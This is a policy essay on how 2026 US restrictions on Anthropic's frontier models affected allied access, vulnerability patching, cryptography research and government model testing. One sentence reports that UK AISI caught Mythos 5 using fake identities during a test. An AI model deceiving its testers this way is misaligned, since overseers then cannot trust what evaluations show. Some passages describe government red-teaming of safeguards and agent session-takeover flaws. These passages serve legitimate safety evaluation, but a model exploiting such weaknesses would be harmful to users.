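Lawyers also doubt that using a hosted model counts as an export, since its parameters never leave the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have it.

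*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers the department's most likely defence, that a rival could collect enough of a model's answers to train an imitation. The rules on deemed exports already exclude compiled software, even though an engineer with enough time can work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that the risk of imitation should likewise not make a model's answers an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada made related arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a court may not rule on the question.

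The Commerce Department could also act alone. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. So no rule required Lutnick to consult the State Department, which manages relations with allies, before he cut off allies' access.

Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, and the company shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that people often reach a model through other software. For example, an American insurer might use a claims program that sends text to Fable 5. Anthropic would see the insurer's account but not whether an employee in Ohio or a contractor in Manila had typed the text.

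American users therefore had a reason to object, and many did. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, and members of Congress questioned the order in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick from Rep. Liccardo's office. This pressure may be weaker next time. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals. If AI companies learn to do this, Washington could cut off allies without inconveniencing Americans, and it would have less reason to lift the restrictions quickly.

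### Britain's request and the G7 talks

The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source quoted in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* said the request had "zero chance". Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) cites an American official who told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" given the purpose of the restrictions. Other officials suggested that Washington was more likely to lift the order for the whole world than for one country, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

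These reports rely on anonymous sources, but they agree that close allies had no special standing. UK AISI had even helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that the restrictions showed the danger of relying too much on a few American providers (Fortune, 2026).

G7 leaders met at Evian in France the next day. Several delegations talked to American officials, mainly Lutnick, about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. One diplomat said these partners could be either countries or companies. If countries qualified, an alliance might be enough to secure access, but if only companies did, an ally's hospitals and banks would have to win approval one at a time. The Royal United Services Institute, a British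 defence think tank, reported in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the leaders' meeting with the heads of AI companies produced nothing conclusive.

Some early users of Mythos kept their access through the shutdown. The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, and the American companies Cisco and Dragos confirmed that they still had the preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The same report describes ENISA as cut off, but ENISA had no working access in early June, so it probably lost an offer and not a tool it was already using. Organisations that Anthropic had chosen in April kept a very capable model, while ENISA, which had waited since spring, had nothing from Anthropic's Mythos line. Most of the organisations chosen early were American, so Anthropic's original selection gave American defenders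 a second advantage in June.

### Release to American organisations first

The administration next asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, the first time Washington had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed on 26 June but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

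On the same day, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. His letter was first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The listed institutions' foreign employees could also use the model, so access now depended on the organisation's nationality instead of the person's. A French engineer could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws at a listed American electricity company but not at a French one. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

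Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained an additional filter that in over 99 percent of cases blocked the technique Amazon had found, though it also stopped more harmless requests. The company promised the US government more early access to future models and their safeguards. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed foreign partners with the government. Export controls no longer prevented Anthropic from sharing the model with foreign partners, but the company still wanted the government's agreement.

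Allies had meanwhile kept helping the United States. In the last week of June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, Axios reported. An official from the United Arab Emirates, a partner and large buyer of American AI, told Axios that trusted partners should help design controls on such technology rather than have controls imposed on them.

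Before NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that European allies were frustrated but that the official programme would barely mention access to AI. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO could benefit from any capability its adversaries had if allies moved first. In July most allies could not do so with Mythos 5, because Washington and Anthropic were still deciding which of them could have it.

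### The trusted-partner list

The White House had begun to build a more permanent system before the June order. An earlier executive order, issued on 2 June, set up a voluntary process in which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its release and then agree with officials on trusted partners for early use. RUSI stresses that the government gets this preview before any other partner and that a classified threshold determines which models it covers. Anthropic announced its expansion to 150 more organisations, many of them abroad, on the same day as the executive order.

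Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI (report reproduced in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) also notes that the White House describes participation as voluntary. In the same week, however, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process. Companies also have good reason to participate after seeing a competitor's main product go offline for 18 days.

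In August officials finished the detailed framework and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process could tell whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. American companies knew little more. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported confusion about the list, though it suggested that membership might be highly sought after in corporate America.

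Secret criteria make the arrangement less useful to an ally, even if it eventually gains access. A government that knows the criteria can train staff, build a secure facility and tell its hospitals when to expect help. RUSI compares the American system with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out European regulators' legal powers to examine a model. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, argues that keeping out allies and their safety institutes also hurts the United States, because it leaves everyone with less shared evidence in an international crisis.

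### How long allies waited

On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had already received a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.6 and now also had OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Techzine, ENISA may use Mythos only for defence, and NATO is also among the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing. The Next Web reported in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. The configuration matters because different versions have different safeguards.

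UK AISI was among the first testers, but its early access proved less secure than that suggested. In September the White House asked for American reviewers to go first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By 12 October it had allowed early British access again, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites The Telegraph.

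| Model | First American users | Allied users | Allies' wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | UK AISI, in the first phase | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Organisations in about 15 countries, announced 2 June | At least 56 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June; again from 1 July | General public, same dates | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 26 June, after the shutdown | ENISA, confirmed 10 September | About 76 days |
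| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | ENISA, by 10 September | About a week |

Allies had no extra wait for Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public. The long waits were for the restricted Mythos models. Washington's order explains only part of ENISA's wait for Mythos 5, since the Commission did not confirm access until 72 days after Lutnick withdrew it. The EU also needed time to arrange secure use, and Anthropic still had to reach agreement with the American government on its foreign partners. Public accounts do not show how much each contributed to the delay.

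Allies' wait for access is long compared with the American lead over China. ENISA got Mythos 5 about 93 days after its launch, which matches Raschka's December estimate of how far Chinese models lag. The comparison is rough, because his figure covers general test scores and RUSI notes that closed models have kept an advantage in the hardest hacking tasks. But defenders benefit most from a model like Mythos before attackers have anything similar, and a wait of two or three months could use up much of that time.

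### A corrected mistake or a warning

One interpretation is that officials made a mistake under pressure and soon corrected it. The shutdown lasted 18 days, older models stayed available, and much weaker systems could apparently carry out the technique that caused the alarm. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that the release of both models had effectively restored the situation before the order. This interpretation explains why Fable 5 returned everywhere at once and why Washington later gave way on British testing, and it fits ENISA's quick access to GPT-6 Astra.

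It does not explain why the government also restricted GPT-5.6, or why officials took control of partner lists in July, after the immediate problem was over. A government correcting a single mistake would also have had little reason to keep the new framework secret.

The other interpretation is that allies can lose access at any time and rank below American users. It explains the refusal to exempt Britain, the all-American list of 26 June and Lutnick's insistence that he could change that list whenever he liked. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Washington had found a chokepoint, though the Commerce Department used it by stretching a law that arguably did not apply.

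But American institutions did not always get access before allied ones. In April, UK AISI had access while CISA, an American agency, did not. The White House opposed an expansion of access that month, but it did not single out foreign users. Anthropic, not the US government, chose the first users, who were mostly American. NATO and ENISA eventually got access.

The evidence for revocable access is much stronger than the evidence for the other part of this second reading. A single shutdown, whether mistaken or deliberate, is enough to show that access can be revoked. An ally that runs its hospitals' cyber defences on an American model has to plan for the possibility that a commerce secretary will withdraw it by private letter in an afternoon. Older models reduce the damage, but they are least useful as a substitute when an ally needs the newest model to keep up with attackers. Kerry (2026),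 in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the episode also undermined the administration's campaign to sell American AI abroad, and several European governments already plan to depend on it less.

There is good evidence that Washington ranked allies below domestic users for the most capable hacking models in June and July, but little that it does so for models on general sale. If ENISA, UK AISI and other allied bodies receive the next restricted release on the same day as American companies, June will look more like a mistake. Another list with only American names would suggest a settled policy. Published criteria, with a notice period before any withdrawal, would also suggest that June was a mistake and that officials had learned from it. A court ruling or a new law on remote access would settle whether the Commerce Department has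 the power, but not how it intends to treat allies.

The clearest sign that the United States had a policy of using access to its models as leverage would be if it withheld one over something unrelated to security, such as tariffs or European technology law. The EU sent a delegation to Washington in the summer to plan technology talks that would probably include frontier models. Regnier said at the time that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", which suggests that the EU already expected the United States to ask for changes to its laws.

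## Finding and fixing software and encryption flaws for everyone

An ally can benefit from an American model it cannot use when the flaws the model finds are fixed in published software updates. These fixes are the best support for the claim that one country's lead in AI automatically benefits its allies, because anyone can install them and Washington cannot easily take them back the way it took back Fable 5 in June.

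A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an attacker do something its developers never intended, such as reading a private database or taking control of a machine. People who find one usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maintainers privately, give them time to write a patch (a code change that removes the flaw), and publish the details later. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the usual wait is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after the patch comes out if the maintainers are quick. The delay gives users time to install the patch before attackers learn how the flaw works.

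Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found one such flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source library (public code that anyone may reuse) that secures connections on billions of devices. The flaw would have let a criminal forge the certificates that identify websites and put up a copy of a bank's site that looked genuine. The maintainers have since released a patch, which manufacturers in China can install as easily as those in allied countries.

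### Project Glasswing

The 50 or so organisations that joined Project Glasswing in April 2026 used Mythos Preview largely on software they build or maintain themselves. Within about a month, Anthropic reported, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical in severity, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

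Most of these partners were American, but they have customers around the world. When Anthropic expanded the project to about 150 more organisations in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of the new organisations maintain code that governments and businesses elsewhere rely on, while others work in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic planned the expansion with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, and each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

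Choosing partners by the number of people they protect is a sensible way to spread the benefit with few accounts, but it doesn't help with software that only one country uses. If a Polish bank has written its own payment system, nobody in Glasswing has a reason to look for flaws in it, so the bank needs its own access to a capable model. Anthropic acknowledged this when it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

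### The scan of open-source projects

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The count of flaws from this scan is separate from the partners' 10,000. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an industry group's report, mistakenly treats the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers as a subset of the 10,000, and concludes that maintainers had fixed less than 1 percent of the total. Anthropic's updates give no overall patch rate for the partners' own software.

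By 22 May the scan had found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6 percent) as real but rated only 1,094 (62.4 percent) as high or critical, so the model often overrated severity. If the unchecked ones are similar, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

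Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by that date, and the maintainers had patched 75, or 14 percent. For flaws of all severities, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), an Oracle engineer's post to a security mailing list, recorded 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches, or 6 percent. Only 22 of those patches were for the 1,066 less serious flaws, so maintainers seem to have fixed the worst bugs first.

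Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of these reports had grown a great deal by 2 November. Its headline figures cover all severities and include flaws that other Claude models found, so May's 6 percent is the right comparison.

| Stage | 22 May, high and critical | 22 May, all severities | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 (model's rating) | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
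| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (1,094 still rated serious) | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 14% | 6% | 12% |

Not every report goes through every stage, because Anthropic sends some to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. In November these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. Some will be false alarms, but the firms confirmed 94 percent of the reports they examined, so false alarms probably explain little of the low patch rate.

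The patch rate doubled between May and November, but the number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

In May Anthropic said the number of patches was small partly because most reports were still well within the 90 days. By November that explanation no longer applied. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws it had reported by May, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have been open. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it and Anthropic can miss those patches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also found many duplicates among its reports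 and stopped counting them, so the May total may have been too high. These corrections would have to be very large to change the conclusion that many flaws were still open.

Bugs also wait to be checked and reported to maintainers. By November, the outside firms had examined only a sixth of the candidates. They had confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers after such a check. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or bugs that nobody is likely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

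### Why maintainers could not keep up

To patch a flaw, somebody has to understand the cause, find a change that breaks nothing else, test it on different systems and agree with the finder on when to publish. Volunteers or very small teams do this work for much open-source software. Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

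Maintainers also have to sort good reports from bad ones, and an accurate report from Anthropic can sit in the same queue as dozens of worthless ones. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its public bug bounty programme after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

Companies that own their code did much better at patching flaws. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that is generally available. Anthropic says the difference is largely because businesses can assign their own engineers to fix flaws, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for a volunteer.

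So a shortage of labour and money held back the open-source fixes much more than a shortage of AI capability did. Yet Anthropic initially committed $100 million in credits for using its models, compared with $4 million in donations to open-source organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The credits can also pay for writing patches, and in June the company said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them.

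Allies without a frontier AI laboratory can still help fix flaws. Finding a flaw depends on the single best effort, but fixing thousands of them depends on how many people do the work. If Germany or Japan paid software maintainers, every extra patch would protect users in all countries, including the United States.

The backlog also reduces the value of the American lead. Other people sometimes find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed Anthropic's published findings and found several cases in which a patch seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. It also describes an OpenSSL vulnerability that another firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Its lead therefore gives maintainers a head start of some months over attackers with similar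 tools, but they lose most of that time if they patch three flaws a day.

### Who is safe first

Glasswing partners get a further head start because a partner that finds a flaw in its own network can fix it, or block attacks on it some other way, before anyone outside knows it exists. An electricity company outside the project has to wait for its suppliers to fix the flaw. This favoured American networks, although no one designed the disclosure rules to do so.

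Until the disclosure period ends, allied agencies cannot see which of their systems are at risk, because Anthropic's public list does not name the program that contains each flaw. For each finding, the company publishes a fingerprint, a string of characters that it computes from the details without revealing them. Outsiders can use the fingerprint later to check that the company has not changed its account. A cyber agency in Tallinn can count the unpatched flaws, but it cannot tell whether any are in software that Estonian hospitals use. This secrecy is necessary because a public list of open flaws would help attackers.

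A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out the flaw from what changed. The Cloud Security Alliance puts the median time from publication of a flaw to a working attack at a few hours, down from 771 days in 2018. The figure comes from a security vendor's blog, and such medians depend heavily on which flaws the vendor counts. But even a few weeks would be too short for many users. Hospitals and power grids often update their systems only every few months or years, because they cannot interrupt service or a regulator has to approve the change.

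An ally whose hospitals update slowly may therefore be in more danger just after a patch is released than before anyone found the flaw. It is still better off than if an attacker had found the flaw first, which becomes more likely as capable models spread. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, not when users install it, so its count of 629 overstates how many flaws are closed in practice.

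### Published weaknesses in encryption

Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption are harder to fix than coding mistakes, which affect one program and can usually be corrected by its maintainers in a few lines. A mathematical weakness affects every program that uses the method, and the only lasting remedy is to replace the method, which takes years. Spies can also record encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption. Someone who discovers such a weakness therefore has much stronger reasons to keep it secret, and allies depend more on what the discoverer decides to tell them.

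Internet encryption was already changing before 2026. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most connections, so the US standards agency, NIST, has issued standards for post-quantum methods that should resist such a machine. Several of these methods depend on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

On 28 July Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a lattice method that NIST was considering as a future standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a software update. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Mythos Preview completed the research in about 60 hours. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which is measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength makes an attack far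 more than twice as fast. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no users and may have spared several governments an expensive mistake. Allied agencies could also easily verify it without relying on Anthropic's word. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that anyone who receives the attack code can watch it recover keys from a weaker version of the scheme.

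The company's other July result was harder to check. It was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither result affects any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes Green's argument that the best time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses is in the middle of a change to new standards, because the standards that survive will deserve more trust.

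Anthropic published a broader set of lattice results on 30 November. One of the four papers described a new attack on some structured lattice problems, and the other three supported the security of certain lattice systems. The attack needs a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists. Anthropic said the findings had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shown the findings to the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing them.

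The panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two of NIST's main post-quantum standards. It expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue switching to them. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The American government saw the findings early, but experts in any country could later read the papers and run the computer-checked proofs themselves.

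### The weaknesses that remain secret

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods "immediately". AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some encryption already in use. The NSA and two other agencies also said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

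They did not say which methods were weak. The guidance told operators to remove several, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but Matishak and Martin note that it did not call any of them broken. It even approved a larger version of RSA as a stopgap.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and gave no exact dates. They also moved the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. This suggests that they take the danger seriously, although they see no immediate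 threat to the public. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the laboratories had not cracked current encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that Britain had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about the discoverers and the secrecy to the NSA.

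Whitehouse's answers suggest that Britain knew enough to vouch for the finding, but he did not say when it learned of it. According to VandeHei, talks between the laboratories and the administration began in the summer, so the US government may have known for months before the public warning. Outsiders cannot tell for how much of that time Britain also knew. Britain has kept its timetable, under which the most important systems should switch to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional". He said this encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

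There is less evidence about other allies. Germany's cybersecurity agency recommended a rapid switch to quantum-safe encryption on 3 December (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026). *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the European Commission said it shared the American concerns and that German officials did not rule out shorter deadlines. The German and Commission responses both came after the NSA's announcement. Germany may have had a confidential briefing too, but neither account mentions one.

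At least one American company outside the two laboratories got advance details. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his firm had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal", according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026). Briefing Cloudflare makes sense because one change there protects websites in every country. But it also means an American business could start planning before most allied governments, unless Washington quietly briefed them too.

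The secrecy harms allies less than it might seem, because the post-quantum standards are public. The Spanish government, for example, can start replacing its encryption now without knowing what the laboratories found. But it lacks the information to decide what to replace first, since a weakness that lets an attacker forge software updates calls for different priorities from one that exposes old messages.

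Allies also have to trust the NSA's motives, because an agency that knows of a weakness before others have fixed it could use it to read their communications, including those of friendly governments. The NSA warned the public about this weakness, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies had expected. That is decent evidence that the agency put defence first, but it does not show what happened between the summer and December.

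### Whether to slow the research

The day after the NSA's public warning, the press reported that the agency had tried to slow the research itself. The New York Times reported that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency (cited in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause but could not establish whether all the laboratories had complied. Reuters then reported that the agency was considering strict conditions on such research (cited in Cornelißen 2026, *Anthropic und OpenAI bestätigen Krypto-Funde*). On 8 December the NSA disputed the accounts of a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The laboratories' joint statement did not announce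 a pause.

American intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. This is a serious concern for allies too, because a stolen method would let a rival read their traffic years before they finish changing their encryption.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, opposed slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wants researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully, but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement, adding that American laboratories are not the only ones. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but that doesn't weaken her argument.

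Goldwasser is right that a pause cannot remove a mathematical weakness. The risk of theft is mainly a reason to guard the results closely, which the laboratories can do while they keep looking for weaknesses. A pause would help allies only if rivals are far from making the same discoveries. The best Chinese open models are about three months behind on general tests. If the gap in mathematics is similar, a pause of more than a few months would let rivals catch up while American researchers stopped finding weaknesses that allies need to know about. If American laboratories are years ahead in this field, the same pause could give everyone time to switch to safer encryption.

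Judging which is true would require details that the laboratories and the NSA are withholding, such as how much computing power the discoveries needed and how much they depended on unreleased models. Allied governments would suffer much of the harm from a wrong decision, but no public account describes them as having a part in making it.

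## Testing models and stopping misuse across borders

An allied government that can test an American model before release does not have to rely on the developer or Washington to tell it what the model can do. Britain is the ally best equipped to do this. Stan reports that Bloomberg calls Britain's testing institute, UK AISI, the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The leading American laboratories have voluntarily given it early access to their models, but in September 2026 the White House asked two of them to stop sharing models with it.

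### What the testing institutes do

UK AISI's staff test how much harm a model could do if someone misused it. They check whether it can break into computer networks or help somebody make a biological weapon, whether users can get round its safeguards, and whether it does things nobody asked for. For hacking tests, they have given models open internet access and switched off some safety filters, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. The results show the developer what to fix before release and the British government what threats its hospitals and banks may soon face.

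The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and directed more of its work towards national security and foreign models. It has since published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

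Two institutes can find more flaws than one. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weak points in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI runs these products on its own servers, so each fix protected customers in every country at once, including countries with no testing institute.

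Developers have reasons to cooperate. They get free work from specialists, some of whom know things about weapons that a company cannot easily learn, and they can tell customers that a government has checked the product. But British law gives UK AISI no power to demand a model, so a developer can refuse, or hand it over too late for the results to change anything.

In November 2024, Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France, Kenya and the European Commission formed an international network of AI safety institutes. So far the network has mainly produced shared testing methods. Members ran the same tests on the same models, in several languages, and compared their results. They found that small differences in how a test is set up can change a model's score. A 2025 exercise covered AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions on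 a computer by themselves. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

This work helps any country test a model it already has, but it does not provide access to unreleased models. For that, an institute in Seoul or Nairobi still has to make its own arrangement with an American company, and even Britain's arrangement turned out to depend on the US government.

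### Britain loses early access and gets it back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September without giving it to UK AISI first. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the American government on adding domestic and international partners.

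Anthropic did not explain the exclusion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that UK AISI had recently caught the previous model, Mythos 5, using fake identities during a test, but Anthropic did not link that finding to the exclusion.

A more likely explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy, made the request. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Two days earlier, Donald Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations.

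The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared their models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. A senior official told Politico that American review came first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

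That last part does not fit what happened earlier in the year. UK AISI had early access to both Mythos Preview and Fable 5, so either the policy did not exist then or nobody was enforcing it.

The security argument is better, because every additional copy or account is another chance for a leak. Still, American agencies can secure their own networks while the British test. Holding the British back makes sense if officials feared a leak, or if they wanted to be the first to know about weaknesses in American systems that British testers might come across. Either motive is understandable, but in both cases officials would be treating one of America's closest intelligence partners as a risk.

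The administration dropped the request within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called this a sign of a softer American stance on international AI safety efforts. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change, and that the restored access also covers Google DeepMind.

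Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, while Politico described a request. The difference may not have mattered much, since the June shutdown had given Anthropic good reason not to treat a request as optional.

The interruption lasted about a month, counting from the first reports on Mythos 5.1. During that month, American organisations were using a model that no British official had examined. Americans lost out too, because UK AISI reports the weaknesses it finds to the developer, and the fixes reach all users. Developers are now free to share with Britain again, but they are no more obliged to do so than they were in August.

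A law requiring testing would give allies limited help, because it would apply to the models that companies want to sell them, which are usually the ones with the strongest safeguards. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 to them. The EU's AI Act has the same gap. It lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models on the European market, so it probably doesn't cover a company's most dangerous model if the company reserves that model for American customers.

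### Banning users in any country

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what people ask the model to do. When it notices an abuser, it can close the account, look for other accounts that behave the same way and warn the targets, all without a court order or extradition treaty.

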